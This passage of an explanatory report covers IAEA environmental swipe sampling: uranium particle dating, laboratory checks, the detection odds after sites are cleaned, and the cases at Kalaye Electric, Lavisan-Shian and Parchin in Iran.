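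Larger particles are much easier to date, because the number of atoms grows with the cube of the diameter. A natural uranium particle five micrometres across would contain about 5,000 thorium atoms after twenty years, nearly as many as the small HEU particle. Suzuki, at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, dated single particles that were 8 to 9 micrometres across and 61 years old. The estimates ranged from 6.2 years too low to 3.6 years too high.

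Analysts can also add up the counts from many small particles. A hundred of the natural ones would give about 100 thorium counts and 60 false ones, enough to estimate the age to within about five years. But this works only if all the particles come from the same batch. If half are ten years old and half are fifty, the sum gives an age of about thirty years, which is wrong for all of them.

Groopman and colleagues tested the method on very young material. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory purified uranium enriched to about 63% in September 2021 and turned it into particles. Groopman's team measured 91 of the particles at NIST over the next three and a half years. The measured ages rose in step with the true ages but were consistently about 0.2 years too high, because the purification had left behind 0.7% of the thorium that had built up since 1989.

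This error can be much larger in real cases. If a plant removes only 90% of the thorium from thirty-year-old uranium, the new product already looks three years old. Leftover thorium can only make a particle look too old, so a young age is harder to dispute than an old one, provided the particle hasn't lost thorium since purification. Under that condition, a particle that looks ten years old was purified at most about ten years ago, so it can't have arrived on equipment imported twenty years ago. Contaminated imported equipment is a common explanation for unexpected uranium, including in Iran.

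An old particle leaves more room for argument, because machining or moving uranium does not change its measured age. A workshop that cut thirty-year-old HEU last month would leave thirty-year-old particles.

Waiting also makes the date less precise. Five years after purification, the small HEU particle gives about 50 thorium counts with an error of 7 counts, which makes the date uncertain by about eight months. After twenty years, the error in the date is twice as large. A laboratory might be able to distinguish two batches made a year apart soon after purification but not a few decades later.

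Particle dating is not yet routine in safeguards. In August 2025 the IAEA reported that its laboratory and others were still developing it, and the agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists dating uranium and plutonium among its top priorities for outside support. Other instruments may make the method more widely available. According to *Investigation of direct simultaneous uranium isotopic determination and age dating* (2024), a laser-based mass spectrometer can measure the thorium in a particle of about a micrometre without making the uranium results worse.

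### Checking the laboratories

By mid-2025 the network had 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission. Some belong to nuclear-weapon programs. One of the two British members is the Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston, and the other is the national nuclear laboratory's site at Preston (UKNNL, 2026). A government under inspection may not trust weapons laboratories, so it matters that samples carry code numbers and that laboratories in other countries make duplicate measurements. The network also includes Russian and Chinese laboratories, which makes a result harder to dismiss when several members agree on it.

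Besides mixing test cloths with real samples, the IAEA runs regular comparisons between laboratories, as do other bodies. In *NUSIMEP-9* (2018), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave each participant uranium particles of a single composition on a carbon disc 2.5 centimetres across. Participants had to measure the ratios of uranium-234, uranium-235 and uranium-236 to uranium-238, and could also estimate the mass of uranium in each particle. Fifteen institutes, including seven from the IAEA's network, took part in an earlier round that ended in 2009. They measured uranium-235 well and had the most trouble with uranium-236. A finding that a particle is HEU is therefore more reliable than a finding that it contains a little reactor uranium.

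These tests depend on reference particles of known composition, and few exist. In October 2025 the Oak Ridge chemists counted only two certified types, both released in 2020.

An error in a reference material can make a particle's calculated age wrong. To calculate an age, analysts need to know how easily thorium forms ions compared with uranium. One group put this factor at 0.53, using particles that Savannah River National Laboratory in South Carolina had made with a planned amount of thorium. NIST had found 0.79. A laboratory that used the lower figure would have reported a twenty-year-old particle as thirty years old. Groopman and colleagues measured similar particles and found about 30% less thorium than planned, because the thorium compound had absorbed water before anyone weighed it. When they applied the NIST factor to the other group's raw data, the results agreed.

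### Getting results sooner

The instruments take minutes or hours to analyze a particle, but the whole process takes much longer because samples have to travel, wait and be prepared. The number of environmental samples has doubled in a decade, from about 300 a year. Balsley and colleagues found that the average sample took a month longer to process than in 2019, mainly because the partner laboratories lacked capacity. A new laboratory usually takes two to five years to qualify, so the IAEA can't solve this quickly by adding laboratories.

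Faster screening could help, and in 2025 the Oak Ridge group reported a method that can measure thousands of particles within minutes. It suspends the particles in liquid and sprays them into a plasma, a gas hot enough to turn them into ions. Each particle produces a brief burst of ions, and the instrument measures its isotopes before the next one arrives. The measured ratios of uranium-235 to uranium-238 had a spread as low as 2%, and the method distinguished depleted, natural and low enriched uranium even in mixtures.

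The chemists see this as a way to sort particles before a slower, more exact measurement. They said it can distinguish groups of particles whose ratios differ by about a factor of ten, so it would pick out HEU in a plant that makes reactor fuel but might not separate 4% from 5%. It also can't detect the rarest isotopes. It uses up the particles it measures, so a laboratory would have to keep some back for SIMS or TIMS.

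Analysis at the site would help inspectors even more, because they could follow up a surprising particle before leaving. The IAEA already analyzes one kind of sample on site, using its COMPUCEA system to measure the enrichment of uranium hexafluoride that inspectors take from an enrichment plant's process and product. But those samples are declared material, in far larger amounts than a particle on a swipe cloth.

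More than a decade ago, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory worked on a field instrument for analyzing particles. One laser vaporized spots on a surface that had collected airborne dust, and two others measured uranium-235 and uranium-238 in the vapor. According to NS Energy, it could take 120,000 measurements in ten minutes. Early tests, which used gadolinium in place of uranium, picked out a few highly enriched particles among many others, although some readings were about 25% too low. That error would matter little to an inspector who only wants to know whether a plant has made HEU. However, the researchers designed the system for collectors that stay in a plant for months rather than for brief visits. In January 2026 the IAEA still listed real-time detection of HEU production at declared enrichment plants as a capability it needed to develop.

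### What no particle shows

Inspectors cannot determine from any of these measurements how much material a site held. One gram of HEU is enough for about 200 billion particles a micrometre across, so a few particles on a cloth are equally consistent with a small experiment and a stock of weapons material. Counting the particles doesn't solve this, because the number on a surface depends on how much leaked, how far it drifted and how well someone cleaned. A wide range of enrichment levels, from depleted to highly enriched, suggests an operating enrichment plant but doesn't show how much material was there.

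A particle also can't show who handled the material. Its isotopes reflect the ore, the enrichment and any time in a reactor, so they are the same whether the uranium belonged to the host's army, a civilian institute or the foreign owner of a second-hand pump. To find out, inspectors have to interview people and compare purchase records, shipping papers and samples from the suspected supplier.

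## Finding traces after a site has been cleaned

Inspectors often reach a suspected site months or years after work there ended, by which time the host may have cleaned it. Washing, painting and refitting a building usually leave some particles behind, but demolishing it and carting away the rubble and topsoil leaves far fewer. Iran refitted a workshop in Tehran in 2003, and by March 2004 it had razed a defence site elsewhere in the city.

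### Why some particles survive

A microscopic particle clings to a wall because the molecules of the two attract each other at very short range. For a smooth sphere on a smooth surface, physicists estimate the force as:

F = A × d / (12 × z²)

Here d is the particle's diameter, z is the gap between the particle and the surface (about 0.4 millionths of a millimetre), and A is a constant that depends on the materials, typically around 10^-19 joules. For a uranium oxide particle a micrometre across, the force is about 5 × 10^-8 newtons, or nearly a million times the particle's weight. Real surfaces are rough and touch the particle at only a few points, which can weaken the force a hundredfold or more, but it would still be thousands of times the weight. The same force also prevents inspectors' cloths from lifting all the particles they pass over.

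Particles also survive because there are so many of them. Suppose a thousandth of a gram of uranium escapes in a workshop. That is enough for about 200 million particles a micrometre across. If cleaners remove 99.9% of them, about 200,000 remain. Spread evenly over 1,000 square metres of floor, wall and ceiling, that is 200 per square metre. Ten cloths that each wipe a tenth of a square metre and pick up 30% of the particles would collect about 60, and the laboratory needs only one. If λ is the average number of particles the cloths collect, the chance of collecting at least one is:

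1 − e^(−λ)

If inspectors' swipes are expected to pick up 60 particles on average (λ = 60), the chance of picking up at least one is practically 100%. If a thousandth as many particles remained, λ would be 0.06 and the chance about 6%. Inspectors who swipe places that cleaners seldom reach have a better chance than this average suggests.

Fresh paint covers particles without removing them, so a cloth can't pick them up, but an inspector who is allowed to take a chip of the old surface can still send it to a laboratory. Refitting a room replaces some surfaces and stirs up dust from others, which settles on the new ones.

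The 14-year-old traces at Lucas Heights showed that time alone does not remove the dust. But the hosts of the 1990s field trials had invited the inspectors and had no reason to clean beforehand, so we can learn little from those trials about how many particles survive deliberate cleaning.

Demolition works better because it removes the surfaces that hold the particles and mixes any remaining particles into the soil. If the same 200,000 particles were spread evenly through the top 30 centimetres of a one-hectare site (about 4,500 tonnes of soil), a 100-gram sample would contain 0.004 particles on average. A team that took 100 such samples would have a 36% chance of collecting at least one particle. If trucks had already removed nine-tenths of the particles with the rubble, the chance would be 4%.

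Soil also contains natural uranium, typically a few parts per million. A 100-gram sample therefore holds about 300 micrograms of uranium, and the laboratory has to find a particle of about 5 picograms against that background. A particle of HEU would still stand out, but one of processed natural uranium would be hard to distinguish from the soil's own uranium.

### The Kalaye Electric workshop

Between 1997 and 2002, Iran assembled and tested centrifuges at the Tehran workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company, which belonged to Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. In February 2003 Iran told the IAEA that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but that nobody had tested centrifuges with nuclear material. It refused inspectors access that month. It let them in during March but kept one building closed, saying that it was used for storage and that no keys were available. Iran refused to let them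 take swipe samples during that visit and again in July.

Iran finally allowed swipe sampling during a visit from 9 to 12 August. By then the premises had been considerably modified, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), one of several reports to the Board with that title. Iranian officials said they were turning a storage building into a laboratory for non-destructive analysis (measuring material without damaging it). The IAEA warned that the changes might make the sampling less accurate.

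The swipes still picked up particles of low enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared inventory, according to the IAEA's report of November 2003. The IAEA told Iran about the particles on 16 September, and on 21 October Iran admitted to "a limited number of tests" with uranium hexafluoride at the workshop in 1999 and 2002. The tests used 1.9 kilograms of the gas and, Iran said, reached an enrichment of 1.2%.

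The swipes were only part of the pressure on Iran to admit this. The IAEA's centrifuge experts had already concluded that Iran could not have developed the machines at Natanz, its main enrichment site, without testing them with uranium hexafluoride. Inspectors had also found 1.9 kilograms of the gas missing from imported cylinders, a loss Iran blamed on leaking valves. On 12 September the Board had given Iran until the end of October to account for its programme.

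It is also doubtful that most of the particles came from the tests Iran was hiding. The IAEA (2004) reported in November of that year that samples from the workshop showed enrichments up to about 70% but practically no depleted uranium, which enrichment also produces. By then the agency leaned towards Iran's explanation that much of the contamination had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. If so, the swipes succeeded partly because the equipment was already contaminated when Iran bought it. If Iran had used clean equipment with the same small amount of natural uranium, there might have been much less to find.

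The renovation also prevented the inspectors from seeing the equipment in place and taking samples around it, which the IAEA said had interfered with its attempts to resolve questions about the centrifuge programme. But some patterns in the dust remained. Particles enriched to about 36% came mainly from one room, and also from balancing machines that Iran had moved from the workshop to another company, Farayand Technique.

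Equipment removed from the workshop gave inspectors a second source of evidence. In early October 2003, Iranian officials told inspectors that all the workshop's centrifuges had been scrapped. The machines were in fact in storage elsewhere in Tehran, and Iran presented them at Natanz at the end of the month. In July 2004, inspectors went to Natanz to recover nuclear material left in equipment and piping from the workshop, according to the IAEA's September 2004 report.

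Nuclear material can also remain after a laboratory is gone. In 2003 the IAEA found depleted uranium in a sample of uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate in making uranium hexafluoride, that Iran kept at its Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories. Iran had not declared any such material. That August it acknowledged having made some in the 1990s, in a radiochemistry laboratory that it said no longer existed. The evidence came from stored nuclear material rather than a swipe, but inspectors would have found nothing if they had looked only where the experiments happened.

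### Lavisan-Shian

Lavisan-Shian was a defence site in northeastern Tehran. In 1989 Iran set up a Physics Research Centre there, which it said was meant to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents and to advise the Ministry of Defence. An Iranian opposition group publicly named the site in May 2003. Iran Watch's *Lavizan-Shian Technological Research Center* (2004) describes large buildings in a satellite image from August 2003 and scraped earth in one from March 2004. Dawn's *Inspectors visit Iran's nuclear site* (2004) reports that much of the topsoil was also gone.

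The IAEA asked for access to Lavisan-Shian on 22 June 2004, after the site came up at a Board meeting, and inspectors arrived on 28 June. They collected soil and vegetation and sampled two whole-body counters, which measure radioactivity inside a person. One of the counters had been at the site. The soil and vegetation showed no evidence of nuclear material, but the IAEA added in its November report that such material would be very difficult to detect in the soil of a razed site. The IAEA also could not verify what people had done there because the buildings were gone.

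The inspectors then traced the research centre's purchases. According to the IAEA's April 2006 report, a former head of the centre who had also been a professor at a technical university said he had used his office at the centre to help buy equipment for the university. Inspectors had sampled some of this equipment in January, and the samples contained a small number of particles of natural and highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's June 2006 report. Iran replied that it had neither acquired nor used the equipment for nuclear work.

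Lewis (2012), in *Say "Landscape Architect" in Farsi*, says the particles came from vacuum equipment that had been stored at Lavisan-Shian and were enriched to 36% and 54%. The IAEA's 2006 reports link the equipment to the research centre only through its purchase, so they don't establish that it picked up the particles at the razed site. Both enrichment levels had also turned up in the centrifuge investigation, and Lewis notes that Iran blamed the supplier for the contamination.

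The IAEA eventually reached a conclusion about Lavisan-Shian without finding any particles there. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) states that at least one disc of natural uranium metal, out of ten available discs weighing about 10 kilograms in total, was drilled at the site in 2003. The metal flakes were then chemically processed there at least twice.

The IAEA at first had only indications that someone had drilled a disc somewhere in Iran, and identified the place after further analysis. It looked for the disc at Jabr Ibn Hayan, where Iran had made similar ones. It could not identify the disc there, but could not rule out that Iran had melted and recast it. If the agency's account of the drilling is right, the clean soil samples of 2004 missed nuclear work.

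### The arithmetic of a clean result

In October 2003, inspectors also visited three locations at Kolahdouz, an industrial complex in western Tehran that press reports had linked to enrichment. They saw no enrichment work, and their samples showed no sign of nuclear material. This result is more informative than the one from Lavisan-Shian because the IAEA reported no demolition at Kolahdouz that would have removed the evidence.

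How much more depends on the chance that sampling would have caught nuclear material if someone had used it. Call this chance d, and let p be the probability of nuclear use before the samples came back. If a site without nuclear material always gives a clean result, the probability after a clean result is:

p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

If 100 of 200 suspected sites had used nuclear material, sampling that detected 90% of those would miss 10. Inspectors would then have 110 clean results, 10 of them from sites that had used nuclear material, so a clean result would lower the probability that a site had used it from 50% to 9%. If sampling detected only 40%, 60 of the 160 clean results would be wrong, and the probability would still be 38%.

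| Probability of nuclear use before sampling | After a clean result, if sampling catches 90% | If it catches 40% | If it catches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 9% | 38% | 49% |
| 80% | 29% | 71% | 79% |

Having time for only ten random swipes instead of 45 can cut inspectors' chance of finding traces from 90% to 40%. A host can therefore make a clean result much less informative by ending the visit early, without hiding anything.

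At a cleaned site, d is hard to estimate. Inspectors can calculate how likely their cloths are to pick up particles at a given density, but they do not know what density the cleaners left. Past cases make detection look easier than it is, because the discovery of particles at a cleaned site becomes public, while a site where cleaning worked and no documents leaked may never attract attention.

A second clean result helps only if the second visit could have found something the first missed. Suppose that, if undeclared activity took place, each visit has an independent 40% chance of detecting it. Two clean results then lower the probability of such activity from 50% to 26%. But suppose the 40% means that the host had a 60% chance of removing every trace, and that inspectors would certainly find any that remained. The first clean result then lowers the probability to 38%, and it stays there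 however often inspectors return, because later visits will also find nothing.

### Why the IAEA did not go back

In January 2020 the IAEA asked Iran for access to two undeclared locations, Varamin and Marivan, but not to Lavisan-Shian. The agency judged that a visit to Lavisan-Shian, by then a park, would have no verification value because of "extensive sanitization and levelling" there.

The arithmetic supports that judgement. If new samples had a 2% chance of detecting past nuclear work, a clean result would lower the probability that such work took place only from 50% to 49.5%. The 2004 samples had already come back clean, and nothing had happened since to make traces easier to find. A visit also has diplomatic drawbacks. Iran refused the two January requests and did not agree to access until August, and it could have presented a clean sample from the park as proof of innocence.

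A positive result would still have been informative, however unlikely it was, and demolition doesn't always remove everything. Iran demolished most of the buildings at Varamin and scraped the ground after 2003, but inspectors found man-made uranium particles there in 2020. They had found such particles the year before at Turquzabad, which had also been scraped. So demolition alone is a poor reason to skip a visit. The case for skipping one was stronger at Lavisan-Shian because inspectors had already found nothing in samples taken within months of the demolition.

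### Cleaning as evidence

Razing a building before inspectors arrive is stronger evidence of secret nuclear work if hosts with nothing to hide rarely do the same. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of hosts with secret nuclear work would raze the site in a given period, against 10% of other hosts. Razing is then six times as likely if the host did such work, and it raises the probability of that work from 50% to 86%. If soil sampling had a 5% chance of detecting the work, a clean sample would lower the probability only to 85%. If 30% of other hosts would raze their sites instead of 10%, razing would raise the probability from 50% to only 67%. Nobody has good figures for the real percentages.

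Owners can have ordinary reasons to rebuild or demolish. Iran said it cleared Lavisan-Shian because it had been ordered to return the land to the city of Tehran after a dispute between the city and the Ministry of Defence. It supplied supporting documents, and the site's later use as a park is consistent with this explanation. Even if the dispute was real, it may have given the ministry a convenient occasion to remove evidence. At Marivan, Iran said a private buyer had demolished buildings in 2019 to recover the metal.

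Timing can help distinguish these explanations. The demolition at Marivan began immediately after the IAEA told Iran about particles found at a different site. At Lavisan-Shian, Iran demolished the buildings after the public accusation but before the IAEA asked to visit, which is also suspicious, but less so.

At Kalaye, Iran refused to let inspectors take swipe samples, altered the building, and then allowed the sampling. This order of events counted heavily against Iran, because turning a storeroom into a laboratory is no reason to keep inspectors from wiping the walls first. By November 2004, the IAEA described the renovation as part of an attempt to conceal the work there.

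Even when a defence ministry deliberately conceals what it did at a site, it may be hiding something other than nuclear work. The opposition group that named Lavisan-Shian, for example, had called it a biological weapons centre. The comparison should therefore include sites with other military secrets, because their owners may demolish them just as readily. The same doubt applies to Parchin, which Iran refitted before swipe samples were taken there in 2015.

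The razing of Lavisan-Shian led the IAEA to ask about what had left the site, including machines, purchase records and people, but the agency did not treat the razing as proof. Iran gave the inspectors a list of eleven activities at the research centre. It declined, citing security, to provide a list of the equipment, which the inspectors could have used to identify what else to take swipe samples from.

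## Weapons work that leaves no nuclear trace: Parchin

Swipes for uranium and plutonium can reveal only work that used nuclear material, and much of developing a bomb does not. The IAEA suspected Iran of working on an implosion device, in which explosives squeeze a core of HEU until a chain reaction can start. A government can develop the explosives, detonators and measuring instruments without any uranium. For some experiments it can also replace the uranium with a surrogate, a non-nuclear material that behaves similarly enough.

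The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) covers twelve areas of suspected weapons work and reports results from environmental samples in only one. It concludes that Iran made a coordinated effort at such work before the end of 2003 and continued some activities later. The agency judged that Iran got no further than feasibility and scientific studies and some of the relevant technical skills. It had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

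### What a swipe could show

| Work | What the IAEA reported in 2015 | What a swipe could show |
|---|---|---|
| Design calculations | Iran modelled a nuclear explosive before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, but the calculations were incomplete and fragmented | Nothing |
| Detonators, and systems that set off an explosive at many points at once | Iran developed both, with features relevant to a bomb and to some other uses | Explosive residue, as in any munitions workshop |
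| Explosive tests on a stand-in core | Information pointed to a test chamber at Parchin | Explosive residue and metal from the stand-in, with uranium only if the test used it |
| Diagnostics, such as high-speed cameras | Iran enquired about one camera, but said it was for conventional use and that it never bought it | Almost nothing |
| Practice at making uranium metal | Information pointed to preparatory work with lead oxide | Lead, which is too common to mean much |
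| The neutron initiator, which starts the chain reaction | Information pointed to tests with non-nuclear material | Uranium if the initiator contained it, otherwise very little |

The lead oxide replaced uranium in preparatory work on a chemical process to turn uranium tetrafluoride into metal. A cloth wiped in that laboratory might have picked up lead, but so could one wiped in a battery shop or on a wall with old paint.

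According to the IAEA's information, Iran chose surrogates for a related project to make uranium salts because it wanted to avoid uncontrolled contamination. It used non-nuclear material in the initiator work for the same reason. Any laboratory has ordinary reasons to keep uranium dust off its equipment, so this choice doesn't prove that Iran meant to deceive inspectors, but it does mean that the inspectors' cloths would pick up no uranium.

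For most of these areas the IAEA relied on other evidence. On the calculations, it noticed that published Iranian papers shared passages and parameters with information it had received from governments. On the detonators, Iran said it had wanted safer ones because of accidents with explosives, and gave the agency a list of five accidents. The IAEA found that the accidents did not fit the dates of the detonator programme and were unrelated to it. In October 2015 inspectors visited two workshops and confirmed by sight that they matched the ones in documents about fitting a new payload into a missile.

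### Clean samples from other buildings

Explosive testing was the area with samples, which came from Parchin, a military complex about 30 kilometres southeast of Tehran. Inspectors first went there in early 2005. Iran gave them free access to the buildings they had chosen and let them take environmental samples, according to UN News (2005). They saw no relevant dual-use equipment (equipment with both civilian and weapons uses) at the location they visited. Iran at first refused a second visit, saying that the IAEA's expectations had already been met.

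Iran relented that autumn, and on 1 November 2005 Olli Heinonen, then the IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards, went to Parchin with two other inspectors to take more swipes (Dawn, *UN inspectors visit Iranian site*, 2005). The IAEA (2006) listed this as a transparency visit, meant to provide assurance that the site held no undeclared nuclear material or activities. In February 2006 the agency reported that it had seen nothing unusual in the buildings and that the samples did not indicate nuclear material (text published by the Acronym Institute).

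The inspectors had not entered the building that later became the focus of the case. A clean swipe from one building is hardly any evidence about another used for different work, especially if that work was small-scale or contained.

### The chamber and the years of refusal

In November 2011 the IAEA published an annex setting out its information on possible weapons work in Iran. Iran had allegedly installed a large steel cylinder at Parchin in 2000 to contain explosions during hydrodynamic experiments. In these tests, explosives compress a stand-in core so hard that the metal flows like a liquid, while instruments record how evenly it collapses. The cylinder could reportedly contain the explosion of up to 70 kilograms of high explosives. Iran had supposedly put up a building around it and used the building until late 2003.

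The cylinder matched a design in publications by a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear-weapons programme. Iran confirmed that he had been in Iran between 1996 and 2001, but said he was working on nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds made with explosives. News reports identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko. *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (Porter, 2011) reports that he denied any part in building such a chamber.

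The IAEA asked to visit the building in February 2012, and Iran refused. Satellite images then showed Iran shrouding the building, replacing or refurbishing its outer walls and replacing part of the roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of it. Iran also demolished five other buildings or structures and scraped the ground over a wide area. On 1 August 2012 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, judged that the apparent clean-up was complete. But its *New Phase of Suspect Activity at Parchin Site* describes an image taken two weeks later, in which pink tent-like material covered the main building and the building to its north. In August the IAEA (2012) also warned that the work would significantly hamper verification.

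Robert Kelley, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), thought that the chamber had never existed. *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin* (Kelley, 2015) estimates that the steel vessel would have weighed about 200 tonnes and the concrete around it about 700 tonnes. Kelley argued that Iran had not shown it could make such a vessel, and that satellite images would have shown its removal. He added that Iran had changed the ground on only some sides of the building, which made little sense if the aim was to remove uranium. He believed Iran did this to find out how good the IAEA's intelligence was.

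### September 2015

Iran agreed to sampling as part of a "road-map" it signed with the IAEA on 14 July 2015, the same day as its nuclear deal with six world powers. An Iranian spokesman quoted in the Jordan Times' *Iran took samples for IAEA at suspect military site* said Iranian experts took the swipes in mid-September without inspectors present. *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA* (Erdbrink and Sanger, 2015) describes how the IAEA monitored them with video, still cameras and GPS tracking. Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, vouched for the integrity of the process and said the samples came from places of interest to the agency, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Confirms Integrity of Iran's Parchin Sampling Process* (2015).

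In *Environmental Sampling in Iran* (2016), Rauf, a former IAEA official, defended letting Iranian technicians take the swipe samples, but he assumed that inspectors would be in the room with a direct line of sight. Heinonen, who had left the agency by then, complained in the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* that outsiders did not know whether the inspectors had watched live or received recordings afterwards. This doubt mainly affects the swipes' negative results.

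Amano and his deputy for safeguards visited the building on 20 September. They saw no chamber or associated equipment, but they did see signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section, and a ventilation system that appeared incomplete. Any missing ducts would have been among the best places to take swipe samples.

Iran said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the laboratories found no explosive compounds or precursors that would have indicated long-term storage. They did find two particles of uranium, which the IAEA mentioned only in a footnote. It wrote that these "appear to be chemically man-modified particles of natural uranium", but that so few particles, with that composition and shape, are "not sufficient to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material".

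In the main text, the agency was firmer about the building, concluding that its information, including the sampling results and satellite images, "does not support Iran's statements on the purpose of the building". It also assessed that Iran's changes to the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

The missing explosive residues are only moderate evidence against Iran's account, because if new walls and washing could remove uranium, they could also remove chemicals. The IAEA's complaint about the refurbishment therefore applies to this result too. The missing residues are also weak evidence against the alleged tests, because a sealed chamber would have kept most of the residue inside, and the chamber was gone. The satellite images were probably better evidence. After Iran disputed them in October 2015 with its own aerial photograph, the IAEA obtained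 new images from several sources, which supported the presence of a large cylindrical object at the site in the summer of 2000.

### What two particles are worth

The Obama administration said nothing publicly about the uranium when the assessment came out. According to Iran Watch's summary of *Uranium Provides New Clue on Iran's Past Nuclear Arms Work* (Solomon, 2016), a Wall Street Journal article from June 2016, officials considered the particles consistent with the evidence linking Parchin to a past weapons programme. Their working assumption was that the uranium came from that programme. The finding did not change the American view that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003.

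Natural uranium cannot fuel a bomb, but it can replace weapons-grade uranium in experiments or form part of a neutron initiator, according to Journal reporting quoted by The Tower. A uranium test at Parchin would therefore probably have left natural uranium, the least distinctive kind.

Heinonen made a different argument in *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank. Iran must declare all its nuclear material, so he wanted to know where the particles had come from and whether more of the material existed. He wrote that the standard next step after an inconclusive finding is to ask for an explanation or take new samples, and that the IAEA's reports did not indicate that it had done either. The IAEA's Board closed its consideration of the weapons questions on 15 December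 2015, 13 days after the assessment. Iran's atomic energy spokesman said in ISNA's *Parchin's case has been closed* (2016) that reopening them was futile, and Iranian officials had said that nobody would repeat the visit.

These interpretations differ less than the headlines suggested. A senior American official told the Journal that the particles "by themselves don't definitively prove anything" (quoted in Hot Air's *U.S. says uranium discovery at Iranian plant last year*, 2016). Heinonen also conceded that two particles were too few to connect the building definitively with nuclear activities. The officials were considering the particles together with satellite images and defectors' documents, whereas the IAEA, in its footnote, assessed only the particles.

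The strength of this evidence depends on how often such particles turn up in buildings where nobody tested uranium. Suppose that swipes would find a few of them in 40% of refitted buildings where uranium had been tested and in 20% of comparable buildings where it had not. If the probability of uranium tests was 50% before sampling, finding the particles would raise it to 67%. If the 20% figure were 2% instead, the probability would rise to 95%. Nobody has published the real rate for Iranian military sites. Iran has processed large amounts of natural uranium elsewhere, and people and vehicles can carry the dust between sites.

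The closest thing to a measurement of that background is the swipes inspectors took from other Parchin buildings in 2005, which did not indicate nuclear material. This suggests that stray uranium was not widespread at the complex. But those swipes were taken ten years earlier, and the IAEA might not have mentioned one or two stray particles of natural uranium in its summary.

The isotopes do rule out one innocent source, the depleted uranium ammunition that some armies use, because its particles would be depleted rather than natural. Dating could in principle help too, since a particle purified after 2003 could not have come from a test that year, but laboratories can rarely date a particle of natural uranium.

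### The archive photographs

In April 2018 Israel revealed that it had seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents from Tehran, including photographs of a large explosives chamber. *New Information about the Parchin Site* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2018), which Heinonen co-wrote, compared the photographs with satellite images and listed nine features that matched the building at Parchin, including its doors, vent stacks and concrete-faced earth bank. Other photographs show workers making a large chamber in a factory that resembles one in Arak, Iran.

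The archive comes from a government hostile to Iran, but if the photographs are genuine, Kelley was wrong to say the chamber never existed. It is still unclear how Iran removed so much steel and concrete unnoticed, though the shrouds over the building would have hidden part of the work.

One document in the archive describes an experiment in the chamber on 15 February 2003. The document mostly refers to a "raw material" but once calls it "U", and it discusses repeating "neutron source tests". According to Albright and colleagues, the document's author measured no radiation outside the chamber afterwards. Samples from inside the chamber and from its waste contained more uranium than the baseline but less than American safety limits allow. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had probably tested an initiator containing uranium.

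The document would explain how natural uranium got into the building and why so little of it remained in 2015, since the chamber was designed to hold the debris. Inspectors would have had a much better chance of finding uranium by swiping the chamber's inner walls or waste tank than the room around it. However, the document and the particles are not fully independent evidence. Albright and colleagues cite the particles as one reason to read "U" as uranium, so using that reading as full confirmation that the particles came from a weapons test would count the same evidence twice.

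The archive also showed a smaller chamber in a second building, which Iran called Taleghan 2. It had a flash X-ray machine, which can photograph a dense core inside exploding material. Albright and colleagues thought tests there might have used natural uranium, but the IAEA had never visited, and Iran had modified the building after 2012. By the time Israel bombed the building in October 2024, the chamber and X-ray machine were apparently gone, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2*.

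Iran then began to rebuild. *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High-Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso) describes a metal cylinder about 36 metres long in images from autumn 2025. It reports "no unequivocal evidence" that the new site was for nuclear weapons, because conventional weapons developers also use such vessels. Israel bombed the site again in March 2026, and by September Iran was rebuilding it under a tarpaulin, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site*. Swipe samples from the new walls could reveal little about tests in 2003.

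### Tungsten, beryllium and explosive residues

Inspectors could look for materials besides uranium and plutonium. Tungsten is the obvious one, because it is about as dense as uranium and can replace it in explosive tests. *Tungsten Use in Nuclear Weapon Simulation Tests* (Kelley, 2015) discusses the IAEA's information that Iran had used it this way. Before the Parchin results came out, Heinonen named tungsten as something to look for. The final assessment mentions neither tungsten nor beryllium in its account of the samples.

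Tungsten has many non-nuclear sources at a munitions complex, including cutting tools and armour-piercing ammunition. Tungsten from nuclear weapons work has the same isotopes as tungsten from a drill bit. The shape of a particle might show that the metal had melted in an explosion rather than come off a lathe, but a test of conventional ammunition could produce the same shape.

Beryllium reflects neutrons, which makes it useful in nuclear weapons and some reactors. Fewer workshops use it than use tungsten or lead, so finding it would be somewhat more informative. But manufacturers also use it in aircraft parts and electronics. People who handle explosives often use beryllium-copper alloy tools to avoid sparks, so a trace on the floor of an explosives store could have come from one of these tools.

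Explosive residues can't show whether an explosive was meant for a nuclear weapon, since conventional weapons contain many of the same compounds. They are more useful for testing a cover story, as at Parchin. Inspectors need separate cloths to collect explosive residues, because burning a cloth to measure its uranium destroys any explosives on it.

If swipes from one room picked up beryllium, melted tungsten and explosives, and swipes from similar rooms nearby did not, that would be stronger evidence than any of these materials alone. Inspectors would need the comparison swipes to know what is normal at a munitions site, but a host that grants one visit to one building can easily refuse to allow them. Even with those swipes, inspectors would have evidence only of an unusual explosive test. To connect the test with a nuclear weapon, they would still need documents, purchase records or someone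 who had worked there.

### The IAEA's authority over weapons work

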